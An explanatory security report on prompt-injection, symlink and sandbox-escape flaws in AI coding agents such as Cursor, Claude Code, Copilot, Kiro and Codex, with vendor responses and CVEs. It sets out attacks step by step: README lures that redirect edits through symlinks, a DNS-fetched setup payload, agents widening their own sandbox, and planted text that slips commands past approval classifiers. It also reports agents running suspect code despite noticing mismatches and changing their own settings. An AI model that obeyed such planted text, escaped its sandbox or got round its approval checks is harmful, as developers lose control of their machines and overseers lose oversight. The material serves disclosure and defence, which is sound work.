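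This gave attackers a second place to put a dangerous setting. MITRE's *Cursor is vulnerable to RCE via .code-workspace files using Prompt Injection* (2025) describes CVE-2025-61590 as a bypass of the earlier Cursor flaw, in which an agent under an attacker's influence could write the setting into the workspace file instead. Cursor fixed it in version 1.7 in October 2025. As with the PHP setting, a developer who saved a workspace by hand could only configure programs they could already run. Many developers probably never looked inside an untitled workspace file, because the editor managed it for them.

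The Roo Code flaw that mrubens described was of the same kind, but the user had to reopen the workspace, while in Marzouk's version the settings take effect immediately. Both this attack and the one on program settings work only if the agent can write files without approval, which was the default for files inside the workspace, according to The Hacker News.

Cursor 1.7 also fixed another way to bypass the protection on its MCP file. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes CVE-2025-59944, in which Cursor's check treated names that differed only in capitalization as different files. Many computers treat them as the same file, so the agent could change the protected configuration by capitalizing its name differently.

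### When every part works as designed

The recipe website's developer might use an editor from one company, an agent from another and an extension from a third. The agent, which has permission to change a settings file, could change it to name the attacker's program. The editor would apply the new setting, and the extension would run the program. All three companies could still show that their product did what its manual describes.

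The editor's maker has a good argument for blaming the agent. The editor's features relied on the assumption that anyone who could change a trusted project's settings could already run programs on the machine. That assumption held up well for years, until the agent's maker gave write access to a program that also takes instructions from strangers' text. Marzouk mostly takes this view, telling The Hacker News that AI editors and assistants "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models and treat its features as safe because they are old. Marzouk wants developers to consider how an AI component could misuse a product's existing features, and calls this principle "Secure for AI".

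But the agent's maker can't solve the problem alone. It can protect the settings files it knows about, as Cursor did, but it can't know every extension a user has installed or every file those extensions act on. Cursor needed two more fixes within about two months of protecting its first set of files. The problem is worse for an agent that runs in a terminal, because the developer may have any editor open on the same folder.

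The extension can do little to help, because a setting looks the same whether a person or an agent wrote it. The editor could do more by asking before it runs a program whose name or location has changed, no matter who changed it. Cursor now treats MCP entries this way. The check would protect users of every agent, but it would also interrupt developers who changed the setting themselves, and someone would have to add it to each feature that can start a program.

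Cursor and Microsoft each supply both an agent and an editor, so they can hardly blame another company for how the two interact. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent and editor come from different companies. Even then, "our product worked as documented" is a weak defence for the agent's maker, because the quickest fix is usually to restrict the agent from writing the file that makes the editor start a program.

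### Patches, identifiers and warnings

The vendors responded differently to very similar findings. The table shows the outcomes The Hacker News lists for Marzouk's three case studies. A dash means The Hacker News does not list the product for that case.

| Product | JSON schema | Setting that names a program | Multi-root workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | CVE-2025-49150 | CVE-2025-54130 | CVE-2025-61590 |
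| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53097 | CVE-2025-53536 | CVE-2025-58372 |
| GitHub Copilot | No CVE ID | CVE-2025-53773 | CVE-2025-64660 |
| Junie | CVE-2025-58335 | – | – |
| Zed | – | CVE-2025-55012 | – |
| Kiro | No CVE ID | – | – |
| Claude Code | Security warning | Security warning | – |

Vendors sometimes fix a flaw without issuing a CVE ID for it. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which makes Kiro and the coding assistant Amazon Q, published the bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* about related prompt injection problems that Johann Rehberger had found. Some commands, including `find` and `grep`, could run without the developer's confirmation. AWS changed the products to ask first, and a copy of the bulletin at OffSeq gives Kiro 0.1.42 as the version that fixed code execution in Kiro's supervised mode. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* notes that AWS issued no CVE ID for the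 Amazon Q flaw, although it had the same effect as the Copilot flaw.

Anthropic chose a security warning for Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code also shows each proposed edit beside the original, which helps developers who already know that a settings file can start a program. Others may approve the edit anyway, or pick an automatic mode because editing text sounds harmless. By 2026 Claude Code also had a stronger safeguard. It showed an approval prompt before writing to the `.vscode` and `.idea` folders, which hold many of these settings, even in the mode that skips nearly all other prompts.

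### What came back in 2026

Similar flaws kept appearing in 2026, though rarely through the same files. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22708* describes one in Cursor's mode for running approved commands automatically. Some commands built into the terminal could run without being on the approved list, and an injected instruction could use them to change environment variables, which are values that programs read when they start. A command the user had approved could then behave differently. Cursor fixed this in version 2.3. In version 3.0, it fixed another flaw, listed by Rapid7, that let the agent write outside the workspace and escape its sandbox.

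Kiro had a leak that closely resembled the JSON schema attack. An AVID entry crediting Aaron Portnoy and the security company Mindgard describes how instructions in a folder's name could make Kiro contact an attacker's website while fetching a list of add-ons, and send the contents of local files with the request. Opening a malicious project was enough to trigger other flaws in Kiro. AWS's *CVE-2026-0830* (2026) concerns folder names that contained commands. In CVE-2026-5429, which AWS fixed in Kiro 0.8.140, the malicious code was in the name of a colour theme. Both flaws are more like MCPoison than CurXecute, because the editor itself mishandled the project's contents.

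The colour theme attack worked only if the user had trusted the workspace. The same was true of CVE-2026-12957, which let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically in the software behind Amazon Q's editor plugins. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes this flaw as a failure to enforce a trust boundary, a point where software should check what arrives from a less trusted source. AWS gave both flaws CVE IDs and fixed them, even though it could have replied, as Anthropic did to Belt, that the user had chosen to trust the project.

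## GhostApproval and DuneSlide: similar flaws that some vendors accepted and others refused

The AWS bulletin on Amazon Q also covers CVE-2026-12958, a flaw that let a downloaded project redirect the agent's edits to files elsewhere on the developer's machine. The security company Wiz had found much the same problem in six coding agents and published it on 8 July 2026 as GhostApproval. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic refused to treat it as a vulnerability in Claude Code, because the user had trusted the project and approved the edit. A week earlier, Cato AI Labs had published DuneSlide, two flaws that Cursor first rejected and later fixed. One of the two has the same CVE ID as Cursor's GhostApproval flaw.

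### Symbolic links

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file that points to another file or folder. A program that writes to a link to a file changes the file it points to. Developers routinely use links, for example to share one settings file between two projects. Git stores links as part of a project, so a link that a stranger adds to a repository also appears on the machine of anyone who downloads it. The exception is Windows, which creates links only if the user has turned on Developer Mode or is using an administrator's terminal, according to Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026).

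Wiz's *GhostApproval* shows how an attacker can use a link to mislead a coding agent. A stranger could attack the developer of the recipe website as follows.

1. The stranger adds a link called `project_settings.json` to the project. It leads to the developer's shell startup file, which is outside the project and contains commands that run whenever the developer opens a terminal.
2. The README asks AI tools to add a line to `project_settings.json` as part of the setup. The line opens the calculator.
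3. The developer downloads the project and asks the agent to set it up.
4. The model requests the edit, and the agent may ask the developer to approve a change to `project_settings.json`.
5. The operating system follows the link and writes the line into the startup file. The calculator opens with the developer's next terminal.

Wiz also pointed the link at the file that lists who may log in to the machine through SSH, a standard for remote access. An attacker whose key is in that file can log in without a password. The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) adds that this works only if the machine runs an SSH service the attacker can reach. The altered file is outside the project in both versions, so Git doesn't list it among the project's changes. The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

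Programmers have known for decades that software should check where a link leads before writing to it. Maor Dokhanian, the Wiz researcher who found the flaw, told IT Brew (*Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks*) that companies rushing to release AI tools sometimes overlook such basic issues.

### What the user saw in each tool

Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity asked for approval before making the edit, but their prompts showed the name of the link instead of the file that would change. Claude Code's prompt, for example, was "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Wiz therefore counts two weaknesses, the failure to check the link (CWE-61) and a user interface that misrepresents critical information (CWE-451).

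In Claude Code, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that the settings file was really a configuration file for zsh, a common terminal shell. Wiz writes that "the agent knew" and the user didn't. Ordinary software writes the approval prompt, using the file path in the model's tool call, so the missing information doesn't show that the model hid anything. That software could have looked up the link's destination itself, whether or not the model had noticed it.

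The other three tools changed the file before the developer could object, as Cursor had done with its MCP configuration in CurXecute. Windsurf saved the edit and then showed buttons to accept or reject it. Amazon Q saved it and offered an undo button. Augment showed neither a prompt nor an undo button, and it also followed links when reading files. When Wiz asked Augment whether the project contained any AWS keys, the agent read a test credential file outside the project and reported its contents in the chat.

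A more accurate prompt would not have stopped the attack on these three tools, because they showed the prompt too late or not at all. They needed to check the link, or at least wait for the user's answer.

### The six vendors' responses

The table is current as of early December 2026. Augment and Windsurf do not appear to have announced a fix since Wiz published its findings, and Google does not appear to have issued a CVE ID.

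| Product | What the user saw in Wiz's test | Response | CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the edit | Fixed on 27 May in language server 1.69.0 | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | A prompt naming the link | Fixed in version 3.0 | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Fixed on 22 May | None known; under assessment in July |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged; no known fix | None known |
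| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the edit | Acknowledged; no known fix | None known |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Refused as outside the threat model; newer versions warn about links | None for this flaw |

Most Amazon Q users received the fix automatically, and the rest can get it by updating the plugin. The Hacker News advises users of Augment and Windsurf not to open projects from strangers. Wiz's table lists both tools as "In Progress", but neither company had sent Wiz any update on a fix. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took from 2 March to 23 June to acknowledge the report.

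SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz. Wiz was therefore judging both its parent company and Google's competitors, although it rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity as critical.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic answered Wiz on 15 February, a day after receiving the report, and closed it as "Informative". It said that users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session, and that the user in Wiz's scenario had also explicitly approved the edit. Anthropic wrote that an attack that needs both decisions "falls outside our current threat model".

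There are more arguments for this position than the short reply gives. As in the MCP case that Belt reported, a stranger whose project the developer has trusted could hide the command in the project's tests instead. Ordinary text editors also save through links without warning, since links are meant to behave like the files they lead to. The prompt was narrowly accurate, because `project_settings.json` was the path the agent had been told to edit. It also let the developer review the proposed change, and a command or a login key should look odd in a settings file. No tool can recognise every deceptive project, so vendors have to leave some of the responsibility to users.

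Wiz replies that users can give informed consent only if they have accurate information. If the approval prompt names a harmless file and the edit changes a sensitive one, the consent is "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz leaves open how far a tool should protect people from malicious projects, but notes that Amazon, Google and Cursor all chose to fix the problem.

### How well the two arguments hold up

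The comparison with malicious tests is weaker than it looks, because Claude Code in Manual mode also asks before running tests. A cautious developer might refuse to run a stranger's tests but allow a small change to a settings file. That is sensible, but it works only if each prompt identifies what the action will affect.

Trusting the folder doesn't amount to consent either, because that trust covers only the files in the recipe website, and the startup file is elsewhere on the machine. The developer could have consented to changing that file only by approving the edit, and the approval prompt didn't mention the file.

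Anthropic has accepted other flaws that involve links. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes one that let Claude Code read a file through a link even though the user had forbidden it to read that file. MITRE's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes another that let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox. The attacker could exploit it reliably only if the user downloaded a malicious repository and ran Claude Code on it. GhostApproval begins the same way, so Anthropic evidently doesn't think that users give up all protection when they open a malicious project. The main difference is that the GhostApproval user approved the edit, so Anthropic's refusal depends heavily on a prompt that left out the most important fact.

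Wiz's appeal to the other vendors is not very strong evidence, though. Amazon Q saved the file before asking, so Amazon could hardly have argued that the user had approved the edit. Cursor and Google are better comparisons because their tools asked first, but a company can fix something without agreeing that it was a vulnerability. Neither of the two CVE records supports Wiz's complaint about the prompt. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12958* describes Amazon's flaw as missing validation of links, and Cursor's record concerns writes made without any approval.

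Wiz is still right about the approval prompt. A developer who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to an edit to another, and the agent can find the real destination with a simple lookup. Wiz recommends that tools do this lookup before asking for approval, warn clearly when the destination is outside the workspace, and write nothing to disk until the user has answered. Anthropic could do all of this without having to protect users from everything a malicious project might contain.

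### SymJack and the approval of a command

Other vendors have also relied on the user's approval. In May 2026, Adversa AI published SymJack, a related attack on six command-line agents: Claude Code, Gemini CLI (and its sibling Antigravity CLI), Cursor's agent, GitHub Copilot CLI, Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex. The developer approves a command that seems to copy a file within the project. A link redirects the copy into the agent's configuration, and the attacker's program starts the next time the developer restarts the agent.

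OpenAI closed the report as a false positive, calling the attack theoretical and pointing out that the user had approved the copy. Google declined it as a case of users attacking themselves, at about the time it fixed the GhostApproval flaw in Antigravity. Anthropic rejected it because its bug bounty rules specifically exclude the use of links to get around permission prompts. Adversa AI thinks Anthropic wrote that exclusion for the developer's own links, not links planted by a stranger. xAI, which makes Grok Build, and GitHub had not replied by 27 May.

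A difference in the approval prompts helps reconcile Google's two decisions. In SymJack, the prompt shows the exact command that will run, and a developer who typed it by hand would get the same result. In GhostApproval, the agent writes its own description of an edit and names the wrong file. The user's approval therefore counts for somewhat more in SymJack, but still not for much, since few people would check whether the destination of a routine copy was a link, and the agent could check immediately.

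### When Claude Code began to warn about links

Accounts give several dates for Claude Code's link warning. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had added the warning to its edit dialog in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. It described the change as hardening that followed an internal review. Anthropic had earlier declined to tell Wiz whether the change was connected to the report, but now said that its system for sorting reports had sent that reply automatically.

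Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists no such warning under 2.1.32, and neither does the copy in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32*. Companies often leave security hardening out of release notes, so the omission proves little. GitLab's entry for the flaw in forbidden files dates from 6 February, so Anthropic was working on links around then.

Wiz's test is harder to explain. Wiz lists 2.1.42 as the affected version. That version came out on 13 February, eight days after Anthropic says it added the warning, but the prompt Wiz describes contained no warning. Perhaps the first warning covered only some links or some kinds of file. Wiz added Anthropic's statement to its post without explaining how it fits with the test.

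The later dates probably refer to other things. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic added the warning around the time Wiz revealed its findings. Wiz says only that versions from 2.1.173 onwards follow links to their destination and warn the user. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.173* dates that version to 11 June and describes mostly small wording changes, so it may be the version Wiz used for a second test. Adversa AI found an improvement in 2.1.129, but it affected terminal commands that copy files, not the edit dialog. Even then, for some sensitive files outside the project, the only clue was in the option to also allow future access.

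Anthropic seems to have added these protections gradually. The release after 2.1.68, in March, stopped the agent from writing new files through a linked folder when the user had turned on automatic approval of edits. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added a setting to Claude Code that makes its file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders, in every permission mode. The setting protects users better than a warning because it doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt carefully, but it doesn't cover terminal commands.

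### CVE-2026-39861 is a different flaw

CVE-2026-39861, which was fixed in Claude Code version 2.1.64, is a different flaw from GhostApproval. *GhostApproval* (Callahan, 2026) mistakenly reports that identifier and fix as those of Claude Code's GhostApproval flaw.

OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) explains that a command inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link to a place outside the workspace, though the sandbox stopped it from writing there. The main Claude Code program ran outside the sandbox, and when it later wrote to that path, it followed the link without asking the user. Neither the command nor the main program could have written to the outside location on its own. In GhostApproval, by contrast, the link is already in the downloaded project, no sandboxed command is needed, and the user sees a prompt.

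OSV credits the report to a researcher called philts, as does Wiz's vulnerability database in *CVE-2026-39861*. Callahan's mistake makes Anthropic appear to have accepted GhostApproval. Anthropic accepted a different link flaw, in which its software wrote without permission, but continued to refuse GhostApproval, in which the user had clicked to approve.

### DuneSlide: two ways out of Cursor's sandbox

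The DuneSlide flaws were in Cursor, which from version 2 ran the agent's terminal commands automatically in a sandbox to spare developers constant requests for approval. The flaws therefore didn't involve a misleading approval prompt. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two ways injected text could get the agent out of the sandbox. Ravia heads Cato AI Labs, formerly the research department of Aim Security, which had found CurXecute the year before.

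CVE-2026-50548 let the model widen its own sandbox in Cursor. Cursor allowed each command to write to its working folder, normally the project folder. The model could name a different folder in its tool call, and Cursor added that folder to the list of permitted places without checking it. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) classes this as a path traversal. Debian's *CVE-2026-50548* explains that the agent could then overwrite the helper program that applied the sandbox, so later commands would run without any limits. The agent could in effect change its own permissions, as Copilot did when it turned off its approval prompts.

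CVE-2026-50549 was a flaw in how Cursor checked links. Unlike the tools that followed links without checking them, Cursor found a link's real destination before writing a file and checked that the destination was inside the project. If it couldn't find the destination, it used the link's own location instead, which was inside the project, and allowed the write. Injected text could get the agent to create a link whose destination Cursor couldn't find, for instance because the target file didn't exist yet.

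Both attacks required only that the developer make an ordinary request that led the agent to the attacker's text through an MCP server or a web search. Ravia gives both flaws a severity score of 9.8. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives the symlink flaw 9.3 under version 4.0 of the scoring formula, and Ravia's score probably comes from a different version. When the record appeared on 25 June, CISA listed no known exploitation.

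### Cursor's refusal and reversal

Cato reported both flaws on 19 February 2026. According to Ravia, Cursor rejected them four days later because its threat model did not cover the misuse of MCP servers, even standard ones such as the official server for Linear, a work-tracking tool. On 26 February, Cato wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened the reports.

The refusal was hard to defend because the faults were in Cursor's sandbox and its path check, and injected text could also arrive in a web search result, with no MCP server involved. Cursor had also fixed CurXecute in 2025, when the attacker's message came through an MCP server for Slack. A vendor might reasonably decline responsibility for a malicious server that the user has installed, but a reputable server that delivers a stranger's message is different, because it is working as intended.

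Cursor's security team may never have agreed with the first answer. Cato had to approach the team separately, which suggests that other staff handled the original report. So when a company says something is outside its threat model, that may only be an early decision by whoever read the report first. Anthropic also gave its first answer quickly, but did not withdraw it in its July statement to Wiz.

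Cursor fixed both flaws in version 3.0, released on 2 April. Cato learned on 1 April that the release would fix the working-folder flaw, but didn't learn until 1 June that it had also fixed the link flaw. Wiz gives 5 June as the date of Cursor's fix, but that is when the flaws received their CVE IDs.

### Why two disclosures share CVE-2026-50549

Wiz and Cato both cite CVE-2026-50549, but for different attacks. In Wiz's attack, the link comes with the project, and the developer accepts an edit shown under the wrong name. In Cato's, the agent creates the link and writes through it without asking. The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both teams, so Cursor seems to have treated the reports as two discoveries of the same fault in how it handled links.

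MITRE's record fits Cato's version much better. It describes the failed lookup, the write without approval and the overwritten sandbox helper, but not a prompt that names the wrong file. The two attacks may overlap in some cases, because a missing target was one cause of Cursor's failed lookup, and a developer who has never set up SSH logins may not have the file that Wiz targeted. But this would not explain why Wiz's tester saw a prompt.

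Wiz lists its version of the flaw as fixed in Cursor 3.0 too. Public sources show only that 3.0 stopped the unapproved writes, not whether Cursor's prompt now names the real file. They also don't cover Cursor's separate command-line agent. Adversa AI tested a version of that agent dated 20 May, well after the release of 3.0, and found that it gave no warning about links. Cursor declined Adversa AI's report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links, but acknowledged that it described a different way to exploit the same underlying flaw.

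## Agents persuaded to run an attacker's script with no bug in the tool

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack they call Friendly Fire. They asked Claude Code and Codex to check a software library for security problems, and both agents ran a malicious program hidden in it. About two weeks earlier, Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that investigates security flaws in AI systems, had shown how Claude Code could give an attacker control of a developer's machine while setting up a project that contained no malicious code. In both attacks, the agent treated the harmful command as a normal part of its task, so the attacker didn't need an unguarded settings file or a misread path.

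### How a model approves commands

As of March 2026, an agent in auto mode could read files and edit those inside the project without review, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most other actions, including terminal commands, went to the classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user.

The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it had read. Anthropic left these out because a misled agent's explanations might make a bad command seem justified, and text planted in a file could mislead the classifier too. A separate check scanned what the agent read and added a warning if something looked like an injected instruction.

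OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes Codex's equivalent, a second agent that reviews approval requests in place of the user. Codex runs commands in a sandbox and needs approval only when an action would go beyond it, for instance to reach the internet. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer sees the results of tool calls, which gives it more evidence but also means an attacker's text can reach it. In PromptArmor's *Codex 'Auto-review' Agent Runs Malware*, a hidden line in a GitHub issue led Codex to ask to install a malicious package, and the reviewer let the package run outside the sandbox.

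Anthropic and OpenAI both intended their systems to stop this kind of attack. Anthropic's list of actions to block includes running code cloned from outside repositories, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) lists running untrusted code among the things OpenAI's reviewer should block. But Claude Code's classifier also treats the repository the user is working in as trusted by default. If a developer downloads a stranger's library and opens it to look for problems, it's unclear which of Anthropic's two rules should take precedence.

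### Friendly Fire

Khlaaf and Milanov tested Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) for the AI Now Institute. They added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and gave each agent a one-line request to perform security testing on the library. Both agents ran on Linux with standard settings, except for the automatic approval mode, which was opt-in at the time (The Hacker News, 2026).

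The library's README now recommended running a script as a routine security check, and the script would start the hidden program. The agents read the README, examined the script and the program, decided both were safe and ran the script without asking the user. In some runs they started the program directly.

The attack worked with all four models, although the researchers wrote it for Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing for the other three. They say they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. The attack can therefore work, but it is unclear how often it would succeed against developers who use these tools.

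### Why the safety judgement failed

The planted text recommended a security script to an agent whose task was to test security, so running it seemed to be part of the task and not obviously harmful. Cruder attempts can fail. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had added an instruction telling AI agents to delete the project's tests and code, and Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped.

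The agents did some checking before they ran the program, but they checked it against other files from the same attacker, who had expected an inspection and planted false evidence about where the program came from. Reading more of the project would only have turned up more of this evidence. A comparison with the official copy of geopy would have been much more useful.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it, but both ran the program anyway. A human reviewer would probably treat either discovery as a reason to stop, so the failure wasn't only a lack of information. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found them.

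Claude Code's classifier probably had less information than the agent. If it still worked as Anthropic had described in March, it received a request for security testing and then a command to run the project's security script, but not the files in which the agent had noticed a mismatch. Anthropic's rules tell the classifier to examine code that the agent writes and then runs, but this program came with the library. Although hiding file contents from the classifier protects it from injected text, here it also prevented the classifier from checking the program it was approving.

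It's less clear what happened in Codex, where a reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox. The Hacker News reports that the command ran directly on the host machine, outside any sandbox. If Codex's usual sandbox was on, the reviewer must have approved a request to leave it, but the AI Now Institute describes only the main agent's reasoning.

Friendly Fire was a laboratory demonstration, and The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using it in a real attack. By October, someone was trying a similar attack. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a file of instructions for Codex on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but told the agent to install a malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation. In the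 company's own tests, mostly with a harmless stand-in, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. A short request to install the package failed, so the document's length and dullness seem to have helped. Codex also changed its own settings in the process. OpenAI could guard against this with an ordinary approval prompt, as Microsoft did in Copilot.

### A project with its harmful part somewhere else

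In the 0DIN demonstration, the attacker controlled a public repository and a DNS record. DNS matches internet names to addresses, and its records can also hold short text. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) describe the attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* as follows.

1. The developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running.
2. Claude Code installs the packages the project needs and tries to start it. The project stops with an error message that names a setup command to run first.
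3. Claude Code runs the setup command, as it might after any error of this kind.
4. The setup script looks up a "configuration value" in the attacker's DNS record and runs the text that comes back as a command.
5. The command connects the machine to the attacker's server, which gives the attacker a terminal with all the developer's access.

The developer sees two lines of output, one announcing that setup has begun and one that the environment is ready.

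Reading the setup command wouldn't have revealed the attack, because the command only tells the project to initialise itself. Someone who read every file in the repository would have found the lookup but not its result, which was in the attacker's DNS record. The attacker could change that record at any time without touching the project, so they could keep a harmless value there while a security scanner or a colleague examined the code, then replace it an hour later.

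The script contained a line that ran whatever an outside server sent. Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the payload. That is true of the payload itself, but a reviewer who noticed the line would have had good reason to stop, even without knowing what the server would send. By their account, Claude Code evaluated the error message and the routine fix but never considered what the script would fetch.

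They don't give a success rate or name the permission mode, but they say the developer had already authorised the setup step. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because it would have shown a routine setup command that most developers would probably have accepted.

### What a patch would be

Microsoft could fix the Copilot flaw by adding an approval prompt for sensitive files. Anthropic also released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, according to the AI Now Institute. Patches like these wouldn't work for a README, which an agent often has to follow. The Hacker News warned readers that there was no patch to wait for, and that the report listed only the versions the researchers had tested.

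One possible fix is to train the model or the classifier on attacks like these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes trying this with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Apollo supplied attacks that had got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is progress, but an attacker can keep rewriting the planted text until something works, so a vendor could never quite accurately say that a particular version had fixed the problem.

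Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a setup command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. This would help with scripts in the repository, but downloads are harder because a server could send one thing when the agent checks and another when the script runs. ahacker1's attack on Copilot exploited a similar gap between a check and an action. The agent would have to keep the text it checked and make sure the script used that copy, which means controlling what the script can access.

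A sandbox provides some of that control without judging whether the code is harmful. If Claude Code had run the 0DIN project with no internet access, the script couldn't have fetched its command. The Friendly Fire program would still have run, but in a sandbox without passwords or access keys it would have found little to steal. But many honest projects download packages during setup, so developers would need to allow exceptions, which attackers would try to exploit. Sandboxes also have flaws, such as CVE-2026-39861 in Claude Code.

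The AI Now Institute goes much further. It advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material, which would rule out much of what people use coding agents for. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that a model update can't solve the problem but rejects the idea that agents are unsuited to defensive work. Mahammadli blames a common setup in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to guard it. This diagnosis seems more useful because a vendor can separate those powers. A sandbox that is on by default and holds no credentials is probably the nearest thing to a patch for either attack.

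### A developer who runs the same script

Suppose the developer of the recipe website works without an agent. Following the README's instructions for newcomers, the developer runs a setup script, and the calculator opens. People would blame the stranger who wrote the script, and perhaps the developer for carelessness. Hardly anyone would request a CVE ID for the terminal, which ran the command it received. If an agent runs the same script at the developer's request, with the same access to the machine, it isn't obvious why the agent should have a vulnerability when the terminal doesn't.

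This comparison fits the 0DIN attack well. The developer had asked Claude Code to get the project running, and a person who followed the project's instructions would have run the same script with the same result. Hall and Engelbrecht advise developers to treat setup scripts in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever an AI tool recommends.

It fits Friendly Fire less well, because the developer asked for a security check and hadn't decided to run anything from the library. A human security reviewer who ran an unknown program on a machine full of passwords would be doing the job badly, but that mistake wouldn't get a CVE ID. The agent's mistake is much more like a software flaw in one respect, which is that it isn't limited to one reviewer. An attacker can buy the same agent as everyone else, practise on it in private, and then use the finished lure against all its other users.

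Vendors could still answer that the user trusted the project. Anthropic and Microsoft gave that answer when they declined Forever Security's reports about the web browsers built into their coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Gal Weizman of Forever Security replied that the tools are unusable without trust, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". The vendors' answer is weaker for Friendly Fire. The AI Now Institute says its attack doesn't require the user to accept Claude Code's trust dialog, and someone who asks for a security review fairly clearly doesn't trust the code yet.

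Anthropic's better argument is that people are worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

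The testers, though, were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and may have been less careful than usual. More importantly, the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, while the one in Friendly Fire looked routine. The results are good evidence that auto mode is better than a tired person clicking through approvals, but they don't show whether it would do better than a person who took the time to examine one suspicious library. In March, Anthropic had cautioned that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

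### Whether automatic approval is a security claim

Unlike a terminal, auto mode and Auto-review are supposed to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. A company that promises its product will approve only safe commands has made a security claim, and that claim fails if an attacker gets a harmful command approved. The failure would be a flaw in the product even if all its code ran as intended.

Whether Anthropic and OpenAI made such a promise is debatable. Anthropic introduced auto mode as "a safer way to skip permissions". In August it announced that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure, and that none of 720 injection attempts in an outside evaluation had succeeded. But in the same announcement it warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Trębacz and colleagues reported in April that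 testers had already misled it into approving commands. Read together, these statements suggest that the companies promised fewer harmful commands, not zero, so one bad approval doesn't contradict what they said.

PromptArmor agreed with this reasoning about its own attack on Codex, writing "This is not a security vulnerability". In its view, users who let an agent approve sensitive actions have chosen to accept the risk.

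In August, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he got code execution in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Anthropic gave much the same answer, calling the behaviour "working as designed", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Rehberger paraphrased the company as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

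That attack may not count as prompt injection. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a comment on Rehberger's post, Willison (2026) first treated it as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. Willison now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings turn its own reasonable steps into an exploit. The 0DIN attack is similar. Claude Code did follow a stranger's instruction, but it was a setup instruction of the kind the developer had in effect asked it to follow. Both attacks might still work against a model that ignored every unauthorised instruction.

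"Best effort" is an accurate description of a classifier. People don't usually call a spam filter vulnerable because it let one bad message through, and the CVE rules have a separate provision for imperfect detection. In Friendly Fire, as far as anyone can tell, the check ran and gave the wrong answer. It would be different if Claude Code had failed to send some commands to the classifier, since that would be a missing check like Copilot's.

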